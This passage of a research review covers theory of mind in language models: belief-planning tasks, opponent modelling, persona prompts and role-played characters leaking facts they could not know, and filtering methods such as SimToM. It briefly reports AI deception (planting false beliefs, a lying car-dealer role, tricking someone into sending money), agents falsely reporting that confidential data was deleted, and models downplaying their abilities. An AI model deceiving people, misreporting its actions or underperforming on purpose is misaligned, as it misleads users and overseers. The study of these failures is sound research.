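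Memory and planning are unlikely to explain an error on the first turn, since the game has no history yet and Alice has already chosen her hints. The models seem to have judged the hints using their own knowledge of the keywords. If they really expected Eve to succeed, they should also have chosen different hints.

Llama 3.1-70B did worse than the other models at naming Eve's exact guess, but this isn't necessarily a weakness. A model that always predicts the true code will be right whenever Eve is, which is about half the time, without considering her position. Scoring by raw accuracy therefore gives credit for the error the question is supposed to detect.

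Another experiment copied a classic test in which a child opens a Smarties box, finds pencils, and has to say what they had thought was inside. Eve first guessed the keywords. The experimenters then showed her the real ones and asked what she had thought before, or what another eavesdropper would think. Most models passed a lenient version, which accepted any answer except the real keywords, though Llama 3.1-70B again did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. No model scored above 10% on a strict version, which required her exact original guess. Repeating a guess at four words exactly is a demanding test of consistency, so I would not draw conclusions about theory of mind from the strict scores.

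A lay summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, published with its presentation at ICML 2026, compares these gaps to those of children under five. The comparison fits the predictions about Eve fairly well, but not the good scores on the lenient Smarties questions. It also may not apply to current models, since the published results only cover models from 2025 or earlier.

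### Planning what someone will believe

Alice tries to keep Eve from learning something. A harder version of the same skill is to arrange events so that a person forms a particular belief. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests this by reversing the usual false-belief task. The model receives a list of beliefs and has to bring them about by moving people and objects.

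Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she is in the lobby. The model could bring both of them into the break room, send Liam out and then move Ava to the lobby. If it moved Ava first, Liam would see her leave. Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or included beliefs about beliefs. The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

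For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the same goals come true, and asked the model about every fact and belief involved. It had to get all the answers right to pass. If a model passes these questions but fails to bring the beliefs about, the trouble probably lies in planning and not in understanding what characters believe. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved at least one false belief:

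| Model | Passed the questions | Achieved the goals | Passed only the questions | Achieved only the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% | 62 tasks | 74 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% | 172 tasks | 26 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% | 222 tasks | 26 tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% | 238 tasks | 16 tasks |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% | 44 tasks | 1 task |

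The top four models scored almost the same on the questions. GPT-5 was last among them, but it was far ahead when the models had to act. This supports Riemer and colleagues' position better than their own experiment does, because the models are newer and each pair of tests concerns the same beliefs.

Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures look like planning failures, since it passed the questions on 238 of the tasks it couldn't complete. GPT-5's 74 successes on tasks whose questions it failed are harder to explain. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may help them on tasks that require them to act. A simpler possibility is that a model choosing its own steps can choose ones that are easy to follow, whereas in the question version it has to follow events it didn't choose.

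Forty people did the tasks with a drag-and-drop interface, after passing two easy ones to show they could use it. On goals involving false beliefs, they did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worse than GPT-5. Their success rate varied less across settings than that of any model that could do the tasks at all. A model that solves a task in a hotel but fails the equivalent one at a wedding has probably not learned a fully general method.

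People and models were both better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues see this as a positive sign for safety, because deception usually requires false beliefs. I find it only mildly reassuring. Creating a false belief takes extra steps, since the plan has to keep something out of sight, so the difference need not reflect a reluctance to deceive. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5, the best of the models.

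The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them and believe what they see, so the model never has to predict whether Liam would rather stay in the break room or would ask where Ava went. MindGames, which Jared Moore and colleagues published in 2025 to test what they call planning theory of mind, instead has players persuade someone by presenting facts in a chat. EnactToM, which Juneja and colleagues released in May 2026, tests functional theory of mind in embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space.

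### Winning without tracking the opponent's beliefs

An agent can also choose good actions for reasons unrelated to its opponent's beliefs, as the simple program did in rock-paper-scissors. To detect this, an experimenter needs to know what the opponent actually believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, therefore used simulated opponents whose beliefs they could read as numbers.

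The game was a version of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each of 50 rounds, both players chose a place. The seeker won a point if the choices matched and lost one if they differed, and the hider's score was the reverse. Some opponents followed simple habits, such as repeating a choice that had just won. Others learned what the model tended to do, or reasoned about how the model was learning about them. For this second group, the simulator recorded the probability the opponent assigned to each of the model's choices and the opponent's own probability of choosing each place.

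Good play was weak evidence of good prediction. Training Qwen2.5-7B on good moves raised its average score as seeker against one of the more sophisticated opponents from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match. Another version, which also learned to write out a prediction before moving, improved too. But Xie and colleagues compared this version's predictions with the opponent's true probabilities and found an average squared error of 0.131, whereas always answering 50% would have given 0.052.

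This is possible because the best move depends only on which option is more likely. A seeker should go left whether it thinks the opponent has a 51% or a 99% chance of choosing the left place. If the true figure is 55%, both estimates lead to the best move, though 99% is a very poor estimate of how the opponent behaves.

Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 recorded games to see where it had difficulty. When they told it the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the opponent's probabilities almost perfectly. Without the rules, its estimates of the opponent's beliefs had an average squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 from always answering 50%. When they replaced its estimates with the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best move in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3%), up from 36 (66.7%).

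GPT-5.4 could therefore follow the rules and use a belief well once it had one, but it was poor at inferring the belief from the history of play. Llama-3 70B had nearly the opposite problem in Riemer and colleagues' experiment, where it played imperfectly even when it knew the next move. The main difficulty may have shifted from using information about a partner to obtaining it, though the games differ too much to be sure. Slater and colleagues' tasks avoid this difficulty because the characters' beliefs follow directly from what they see.

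The histories may not have contained enough information to work out the opponents' beliefs exactly, because different beliefs can lead to the same moves. But they did contain some useful information, since a smaller, specially trained model made better forecasts from the same observations. The opponents' "beliefs" are numbers in a program, and a language model has read a great deal about people but nothing comparable about these opponents, so it might do better at inferring what a colleague believes. The tests with supplied beliefs used only six recorded games.

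### Simulated characters and deployed agents

Most requests at work are more ambiguous than games, which have fixed rules and clear scores. In *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025), the model had to interpret what someone said before acting on it. The study used Concordia, a framework in which a language model plays each character and another part of the program, the Game Master, describes what happens as a result.

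In one story, someone asks, "Can you open the window?" The window has a broken handle, and who knows this differs between versions of the story. If only the listener knows, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other does, the speaker must be asking whether the window can be opened despite the handle. The model chose the listener's next action from four options.

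Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 such simulations, which also covered hints, threats and irony. The model often chose the wrong action, and it did no better when its prompt stated what the other character knew. They conclude that it matches patterns in language instead of reasoning about beliefs. Their abstract refers to GPT-4, but they tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in November 2024.

The window story is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears. When only one character knows that the handle is broken, the right action depends only on what the listener knows. A listener who knows should say so, and one who doesn't should try the window. The answer depends on the speaker's mind only when both characters know about the handle and know that they both know. Since the model did about equally badly in all the versions, its main problem may have been matching an action to the character's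 own knowledge, or understanding the task at all.

The Game Master had a separate problem with memory. It summarised each character's observations and actions, then used the summary to work out the consequences. In one case, the summary left out a character's belief that someone had noticed his sister, and the consequences no longer made sense. No theory of mind could have recovered a belief that was missing from the text. Similarly, an assistant that summarises old meetings to save space could lose the fact that Ana left early.

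Agents in real use also provide some evidence, though it is much less controlled. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 their own email accounts, chat access and computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper reports, among other problems, that agents said they had deleted confidential information when it was still accessible.

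An agent that wrongly believes it has deleted secret information is wrong about what other people can see. But it may have only failed to check whether the deletion worked, rather than misjudged anyone's mind. Researchers with a log of the agent's actions could distinguish these explanations by giving it an accurate list of who can open the file and checking whether it still treats the information as secret. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so their results show that such mistakes happen, but not how often.

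## What a persona prompt changes and what it leaves in place

A persona prompt strongly affects how a language model's answers sound but has much less effect on what information they use. Most models with downloadable weights readily use facts that their character could not have learned, even when they can correctly state that the character missed them. The leading proprietary models of 2026 mostly keep such facts out of their answers, though for some this depends on the prompt's layout.

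### How a description changes the next word

A language model calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens before it:

*P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ)

A persona prompt adds tokens to the context the model uses to predict the next token. Starting with "You are Ana, a cautious project manager" makes phrases that cautious project managers use in the training text more probable, and other phrases less probable. The model's weights stay the same. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* compares the prompt to the initial conditions of a simulation, from which the model predicts what happens next.

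A persona description brings in whatever the training text associates with it, including tone and vocabulary as well as the values and opinions that writers attribute to such people, fairly or not. A model playing a farmer will tend to express the views that the text associates with farmers, which may or may not match what real farmers think.

The prompt leaves everything the model learned in training in its weights, just as it leaves Ana's transcript in place. But Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, found that models answered less accurately when playing a character than when playing none, and traced this to a shift in how the models represented time internally. The same models kept answering questions about the years after their character's death, so the role had not limited their knowledge to the character's lifetime.

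Models can also fit a persona by performing below their ability, as the title of *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* indicates. But playing a less able person is different from withholding one particular fact. A model can learn how confused or unskilled people talk from its training text, but that text has no examples of what Ana would say about a deadline that Ben changed an hour ago.

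### Role-play as a description of what models do

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that role-play is the best way to understand all chatbots, not just those with a persona prompt. A chatbot's context usually begins with a description of a helpful assistant. The most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say, so the model plays that part. People can then say that the character "believes" or "wants" something without claiming that the underlying model does.

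They add that a model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a role. Suppose someone plays 20 questions with a chatbot, which has to think of an object and answer yes or no. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, many versions of Ana fit the prompt "You are Ana", and each reply rules some of them out.

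The paper by Shanahan and colleagues also makes a good case for treating role-play as a real ability rather than just surface imitation. In one example, a model plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. A model that did this reliably would be adapting its actions to what each buyer knows, which is functional theory of mind. The paper also points out that role-played actions can have real consequences. If a model with access to email tricks someone into sending money, the victim still loses the money, even if the model was only playing a role.

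By the same standard, a model that plays Ana well should tell the client Friday. Whether models do this depends on what they have learned to treat as a likely continuation. In another example from the paper, a model whose training data ends before the 2022 World Cup final says that France are the champions, as a well-informed person in 2018 would. This is easy because the model has no later information to hold back. Playing Ana may be difficult because the model has to speak for someone who doesn't know everything in its context.

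The account describes base models, which have learned only to continue text, and Shanahan and colleagues were unsure how far it applies after further training. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that today's assistants have much more stable characters than base models, which drift between voices. If so, a persona prompt makes an assistant with settled habits play someone else. One of those habits is giving users the information they ask for, which Ana can't do.

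### Measuring whether a character uses what it can't know

In many games and simulations, a program records who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. It passes this record to a language model, which speaks as one of the characters. The model therefore receives more information than its character has. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether that extra information gets into what the character says.

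In one scene, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal town. The record includes Alex's remark, "The glove is in the church", but marks it as inaudible to Mira. A companion asks her what she has learned about the item and its location. Qwen3.5-9B replied that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". Asked in a separate prompt whether Mira had heard the remark, the same model answered no.

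A character might also name the right place by guessing. Zhang therefore gave every scene a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. The fact in a scene's own version is the target, and the fact in its twin is the foil. A reply uses a fact if it names the object or the place. Net use is the average, over all replies, of

*D* = *I*(target) − *I*(foil)

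where each *I* is 1 if the reply uses that fact and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares Qwen's two replies with those of an imaginary character who always guesses the church:

| Speaker | Hidden fact | Target | Foil | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B as Mira | Glove, church | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B as Mira | Broom, stairwell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Character who guesses "church" | Glove, church | 1 | 0 | 1 |
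| Character who guesses "church" | Broom, stairwell | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Qwen averages 1, a net use of 100 percentage points. The guesser averages zero because its lucky hit in one version cancels its miss in the other.

A model could also reach zero by never telling its companion anything. Zhang's control scenes rule this out by making the same speech accessible, for example by marking it as audible. Permitted use is the share of replies in these scenes that use the fact. A model that follows the character's access should have low net use and high permitted use.

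### What open-weight models did

Zhang tested 11 models with downloadable weights and at most 40 billion parameters. In the first of three studies, the models played characters from a role-playing game who were present when someone spoke. The speech was either in a language not on the character's list, or in English but marked as inaudible. Net use averaged 66.7 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72.2 points for speech it couldn't hear. Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions. Gemma-4-31B, playing a character who couldn't hear the speech, described it as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

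Most of the models had read the record correctly. When asked whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes with correct answers, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than overall. Misreading explains more of the results for hearing, where Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano recognised the limit in only 34% and 54% of scenes. One reply stated the limit but still leaked what was said: the character couldn't understand a word, but had caught something about an envelope and the parking lot.

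This resembles the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind in SimpleToM, but here the model speaks freely instead of choosing between two options. The companion's question could partly explain the result, since asking what someone said invites an answer. Net use was highest for that question, at 81.7 points, but it was still 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught the speech, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next.

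Stating the limit more plainly helped only some models. Adding a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points on average, but six models stayed between 39 and 69 points. Larger models were not generally better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points in the smallest model to 82.7 in the 9-billion-parameter one. The smallest models may make less use of anything in the scene.

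The second study used simpler scenes and included actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read. On a fresh set of scenes with invented characters, net use was:

| What the character missed | Net use (points) |
|---|---|
| Speech it couldn't hear | 74.7 |
| Private message to someone else | 72.0 |
| Action it couldn't see | 60.6 |
| Speech in an unknown language | 35.6 |

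The private messages are closest to office work, where an assistant may see an exchange between Ben and Carla and then write on Ana's behalf. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose which of two places to search, switching the place named in the hidden fact shifted their choices towards the new place by 49 to 63 points.

### Whose viewpoint the model writes from

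If "You are Ana" put a model in Ana's position, the model should produce far fewer leaks when speaking as her than when writing her lines from outside. Zhang's third study tested this by giving open-weight models the same scenes and having them speak as the character, write the character's line as the scene's author, or describe the scene as a narrator. The narrator was free to reveal everything, so its score shows only that the models could use the content.

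| The model writes as | Net use, unknown language | Net use, unheard speech | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 82 | 87 | 88% |
| The scene's author | 76 | 81 | 84% |
| A narrator | 95 | 97 | 98% |

The models leaked slightly more information when speaking as the character than when writing as the author. Their use of the first person therefore seems to be mostly grammatical, since "I" refers to the character but the content draws on the whole scene. Zhang suggests that this comes from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things the characters failed to notice.

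The comparison doesn't prove that the models adopt an author's viewpoint. Good novelists keep secrets from their characters, so writing as an author doesn't require leaking information to them. Perhaps the models had no particular viewpoint in either case and just continued from everything in the context. Zhang measured only what the models wrote, not what happened inside them. The result is still strong evidence against the weaker claim that assigning a role is enough to make a model set aside what the role can't know. An explicit rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but it also lowered permitted use by 9.

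### Models that kept the limit

Zhang also ran the main conditions of the first study on six proprietary models and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model with downloadable weights. Zhang asked all seven to report what someone said, the question that produced the most leaks in the smaller models.

| Model | Net use, unknown language | Net use, unheard speech | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
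| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 93.8% |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely used information their character had missed, but almost always used the same information when the character had access to it. This is good evidence that role-play can include the limits of what a character knows, as the car-dealer example requires. It also means that the open-weight models' high scores can't be explained by an impossible or badly explained task.

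Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, but those results come from its lowest reasoning setting. At high reasoning effort, its net use for unknown languages fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points while its permitted use stayed at 100%, so the model could keep to the limit but needed to reason first.

Reasoning helped open-weight models much less. Across seven of them, turning it on left net use of speech in unknown languages unchanged and lowered net use of unheard speech by 8.5 points. Almost all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18 points. With reasoning on, GLM-4.7-Flash's leakage of speech in unknown languages rose from 63 to 89 points. Its reasoning sometimes included the fact that the character didn't understand the language but still used the content.

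### Small changes that brought the leak back

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B presented a puzzle. For the same kind of unheard speech, they scored 51 and 60 points in the first study but only 4 and 9 in the second. The two studies differed in their general instructions, the description of the character, the layout of the scene record and the wording of the question. Zhang started from the second study's prompts and replaced these features one at a time with those of the first, then replaced all four together. Net use of unheard speech, in points, changed as follows:

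| Feature replaced | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| General instructions | 0 | 10 | 9.9 | not run |
| Character sheet | 1 | 68 | 15.1 | 0 |
| Layout of the record | 62 | 19 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Question | 14 | 9 | 9.4 | not run |
| All four | 100 | 78 | 13.0 | 21.4 |

None of these changes gave the character access to the speech. Changing only the character sheet raised Qwen from 9 to 68 points, and changing the layout raised Gemma from 0 to 62. Both effects appeared again on 96 new scenes, where Gemma rose from 0 to 96 points. Neither change alone affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all four together raised it to 21.4 points.

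Describing the persona with a character sheet instead made Qwen much worse at staying within what that character could know. The sheet made no difference for Gemma, so avoiding one kind of persona prompt can't fix the problem. A good score with one prompt is also weak evidence about the score with another, at least for these models.

The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four changes, so their results are harder to attribute to a lucky match with one format. Still, the scenes are short, with a single hidden fact, and Zhang ran most of the conditions for proprietary models only once. The leading models still made mistakes about who knew what in FANToM's longer conversations, so these results may not hold for an hour-long transcript with several people.

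### Knowledge that comes from training

Leaving Alex's remark out of a prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the example of an ancient Roman who is asked how to write Python. The Roman should be confused, but a model playing him may start coding, which they called character hallucination.

Shao and colleagues changed the model's weights instead of its prompt. They trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to play nine characters, including Beethoven and Cleopatra. The training data included "protective" scenes in which the character is baffled by repeated questions about things they can't know. They reported that a small number of these scenes was enough for the copies to feign ignorance on new questions too.

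Python is an easy case because it is obviously out of place in ancient Rome. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested harder cases by placing characters at a particular moment in their own story. For example, an interviewer asks Harry Potter, in his first year at school, who his wife is. The prompt explicitly told the model not to mention anything from the character's future, but GPT-4o complied on only 46% of such questions. It scored 90% on questions about past events the character had witnessed, where it could use what it knew.

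GPT-4o still scored 6.26 out of 7 for matching the character's personality, though it often didn't limit itself to what the character would know. The score may be somewhat high, because another language model assigned it, and Ahn and colleagues noticed that this model seemed to rate replies higher when they revealed more.

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether a model recognises the limits of a character's knowledge and whether it stays within them, using 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. A model playing Shakespeare might first have to say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, it has to say who taught her to play chess, with "I cannot answer that question" among the five options. The gap between the two abilities is the share of cases in which a model recognised the limit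 but still answered the factual question.

| Model | Recognised the limit | Declined to answer | Gap, modern concepts | Gap, people from other worlds or times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% |

When playing historical characters, the newer models had nearly stopped talking about things like smartphones, but they still answered most questions about people such as Beth Harmon. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts.

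Another explanation is that the questions look like a quiz. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" could appear in any trivia game, unlike "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?", which is addressed to Shakespeare. The prompt told the model to "select the correct answer" but also to choose what the character would say, so the instructions conflicted. The right response was always to deny knowledge and decline, so the test can't show whether a model would answer when it should. At least one character, Rocky Balboa, is also wrongly grouped with figures from before 1900.

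Han and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure to suppress stored facts, which fits the newer models well but GPT-4o poorly. When Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised a limit and answered anyway, it gave the true answer in 388 of roughly 410 cases, and it nearly always knew that answer without a role. By the paper's figures, GPT-4o chose the true answer in only 60 of about 570 such cases and a false one in the rest. Most of the time it was making something up in character, which breaks the character's limits without leaking any knowledge.

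GPT-4o also declined to answer the chess question more often, 80.6% of the time instead of 10.4%, when it first had to say in the same conversation whether Shakespeare knew Beth Harmon. The first question may have prompted the model to apply the limit on what Shakespeare could know, or the model may just have been staying consistent with its earlier "No".

### Personas that fade

The manner a persona prompt produces is not permanent either. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, the same four models rated how strongly the latest part showed ADHD symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the persona.

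Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, and by the end the student showed little of the behaviour its persona described. Repeating the full persona three times during the conversation raised the final score to 13.2, and a two-sentence reminder raised it to 10.9. In the best method, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote specific corrections, but the score still fell to 18.9.

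Part of the fall in symptoms may be natural, since a real student might also show fewer once the talk moves on from lessons. Leins and colleagues compared the conditions with each other, not with real students. But every condition used the same scenario, so a change of subject can't easily explain why reminders made such a difference. A common explanation for drift is that the persona makes up a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows, and the model gives it less attention.

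The influence of hidden facts was more persistent in Zhang's experiments. After four neutral exchanges, net use in four open-weight models was still between 51 and 71 points, and for speech in an unknown language it had risen by 15.6 points. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but over a long conversation the model may well lose Ana's caution before it stops mentioning Wednesday.

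### One script writer or two informed agents

One model can write all the dialogue in a simulation even when each character has its own persona. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested what difference this makes, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. They gave two characters private goals, such as selling a chair for a good price or finding out whether they had a friend in common, and compared three modes. In script mode, one model had both characters' information and wrote the whole dialogue. In agents mode, two models took turns, each with only its own character's information. In "mindreaders" mode, two models took turns, but each also had the other character's goals and secrets.

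Scripts looked far more successful. The characters agreed on a sale in 94% of scripted negotiations, compared with 30% of those between separate agents. When looking for a mutual friend, scripted characters named the right person after 13% of the conversation on average, compared with 39% for agents. The scripted characters had no way of knowing whom to name so early, but the model writing their lines had read both lists of friends.

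Mindreaders did about as well as scripts at finding the mutual friend, so access to the other person's information explains most of the scripts' advantage there. In negotiations, mindreaders did significantly worse than scripts, so the 94% reflects more than access to that information. A single writer apparently also tends to bring its characters to an agreement.

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on scripted dialogues and had it act as separate agents again. It now closed 93% of sales but barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had apparently learned to be agreeable, and it copied the scripts' pattern of naming a friend straight away, which doesn't work for an agent that hasn't seen the other agent's list.

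These are old models, and newer ones may negotiate better in either mode. But the program that runs the simulation, not the personas, determines what each speaker can see, and published descriptions sometimes leave this out. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, to find out that its initial version had one model write the whole conversation as a script.

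## Removing what the character does not know before the model answers

A model may repeat facts its character missed because those facts are in the model's input. One remedy is to remove them before the model answers. This perspective filtering works almost perfectly when a program has a correct record of what each character saw and heard. When a language model does the filtering itself, it often leaves in something the character missed or removes something the character knew.

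### SimToM step by step

SimToM, the method from *Think Twice*, calls the same model twice. The first call contains the story and asks which events the character knows about. The second contains only the events that the first call returned, followed by the question. For Ana, the story might be:

1. Ana, Ben and Carla agree to deliver on Friday.
2. Ana leaves the call.
3. Ben remembers that the test lab closes on Thursday.
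4. Ben and Carla move the deadline to Wednesday.
5. The client calls Ana and asks when the work will arrive.

The first call should return events 1, 2 and 5. The second prompt then consists of those three lines, the same persona prompt as before ("You are Ana"), and the question of what she will tell the client. Friday is the only delivery date left in the transcript, so the model no longer has to ignore Wednesday.

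In the experiments, the first call also contained rules. Under the rules for ToMi, a set of template stories modelled on Sally-Anne, characters know what happens in a room while they are in it, but not what happens there after they leave. The model therefore applied a human-written definition of what a character knows.

### Separating filtering from imagining

SimToM combines filtering with imagining being the character. Its ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, help to separate the two. They date from 2023 and used GPT-3.5, so the scores say little about current models. Each ToMi question had two options:

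| What GPT-3.5 was given | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Story and question | 67% | 54% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 34% | 78% |
| Same instruction, plus the rules about rooms | 79% | 48% |
| One prompt to filter, imagine being the character and answer | 59% | 60% |
| SimToM (two calls) | 81% | 51% |
| SimToM with three examples of good filtering | 86% | 63% |
| Story filtered by people | 96% | – |

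The one-prompt version and SimToM both instructed GPT-3.5 to filter the story and to take the character's place. With the one-prompt version, which left the whole story in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 59% on false beliefs, worse than with no help. It scored 81% with SimToM, which removed what the character did not know before the model answered. Making two calls was not enough, since GPT-3.5 scored only 32% when the first call was for general reasoning instead of filtering. These results show that imagining, even with an instruction to filter, was a poor substitute for removing the text, but they can't show whether imagining adds anything, because every version that filtered the story also included "You are Ana" or its equivalent.

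SimToM looks less impressive once true beliefs are considered, because its 51% there is no better than guessing. *Think Twice* concludes that the rules did not inflate SimToM's advantage, but adding them to step-by-step reasoning brought its false-belief score close to SimToM's and lowered its true-belief score by 30 points. The rules may have led GPT-3.5 to answer with the object's old location whether or not the character saw it move. GPT-4 benefited more clearly from SimToM. Its score rose from 26% to 88% on false beliefs and fell only from 91% to 82% on true ones.

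*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) examined how GPT-3.5 filtered the stories for 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. In 18% of the questions, the model kept an event the character had missed, and in 30% it removed one the character knew about. In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves before Owen moves it to a bottle. The filtered story contained only Liam's arrival and departure. GPT-3.5 then answered that Liam would look in the bottle, which was still in the list of options.

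Newer models are better at filtering out what the character does not know, but they also benefit less from doing so. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested SimToM on BigToM, a set of more natural stories. GPT-5.4 scored 99.0% both with SimToM and with step-by-step reasoning. With the smaller Gemma-4-26B, SimToM lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 88.0% to 78.5%, which suggests that the model was still removing too much information.

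### Stating the ignorance instead of hiding the event

Jeon and Lee propose leaving the story intact. Their prompt tells the model to state what the character does and does not know before it answers, for example "Ana does not know that Ben and Carla moved the deadline." On false-belief questions from FANToM's conversations, GPT-4o scored 91.5% with this prompt and 79.6% with SimToM. The mental-state reminders that Saxena and colleagues tested on SimpleToM use the same principle.

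Deleting text seems to cause problems of its own. When Jeon and Lee had GPT-3.5 write the same explanation and then delete what the character didn't know, its score on FANToM's false-belief questions fell from 58.1% to 34.6%. They attribute the drop to the strict output format that deletion requires. Shortened conversations may also be hard to follow because later remarks refer back to earlier ones.

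These are still multiple-choice questions. Stating the limit was much less reliable in Zhang's free conversations.

### Listing first, self-filtering and the character view

The simplest remedy Zhang tested for such leaks asks the model to list what its character can perceive and understand, and then to reply from that list. This prompt cut net use of the hidden facts by 65% on average and barely reduced the use of permitted facts. But it helped only when the list left out the hidden facts. Four models wrote such lists and then leaked almost nothing, whereas GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden facts in 91% of its lists when they came from speech the character couldn't understand.

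Self-filtering has the model rewrite the scene from the character's position before it speaks. The third remedy, the character view, leaves this to the program that runs the scene, which passes on the events its record marks as accessible and replaces the others with whatever the character could still observe. If Alex hides something out of Mira's sight, her view contains only "Alex appears to put something away." The table compares these two methods on six open-weight models, giving net use in points and then permitted use in %:

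| What the character missed | Whole scene | Self-filtering | Character view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech it couldn't hear | 57.2 / 89.7 | 47.7 / 93.5 | 0.1 / 89.0 |
| Speech in an unknown language | 31.0 / 91.5 | 2.0 / 62.9 | −0.1 / 87.8 |
| Action it couldn't see | 45.7 / 79.3 | 22.2 / 81.5 | −0.1 / 80.5 |
| Private message to someone else | 56.8 / 94.2 | 4.8 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 90.9 |

Self-filtering stopped most leaks of private messages and foreign speech, but the models also discarded many messages and remarks that their character could understand. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who spoke Japanese. Self-filtering removed very little of the unheard speech.

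Across all 11 open-weight models, the character view lowered average net use from 60.7 points to zero. A model can name a fact missing from its input only by guessing, and net use subtracts guesses, so the zero mainly confirms that the program removed the right text. The more useful finding is that characters kept the knowledge they were entitled to, with permitted use rising by 0.6 points. When Zhang instead deleted inaccessible events entirely for four of the models, characters reported the observable part of an event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

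That observable part can matter. If Ana's view shows that Ben and Carla were still talking when she left, she has a reason to tell the client, "Friday, but let me check."

### Belief trackers and separate memories

SimToM and the character view prepare one character's input at a time, while a belief tracker keeps a record for every character as the story unfolds. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymbolicToM, a belief tracker that stores each record as a graph of simple facts, such as that the celery is in the basket. One graph holds the true state of the world, and the others hold what each character believes and what each thinks the others believe.

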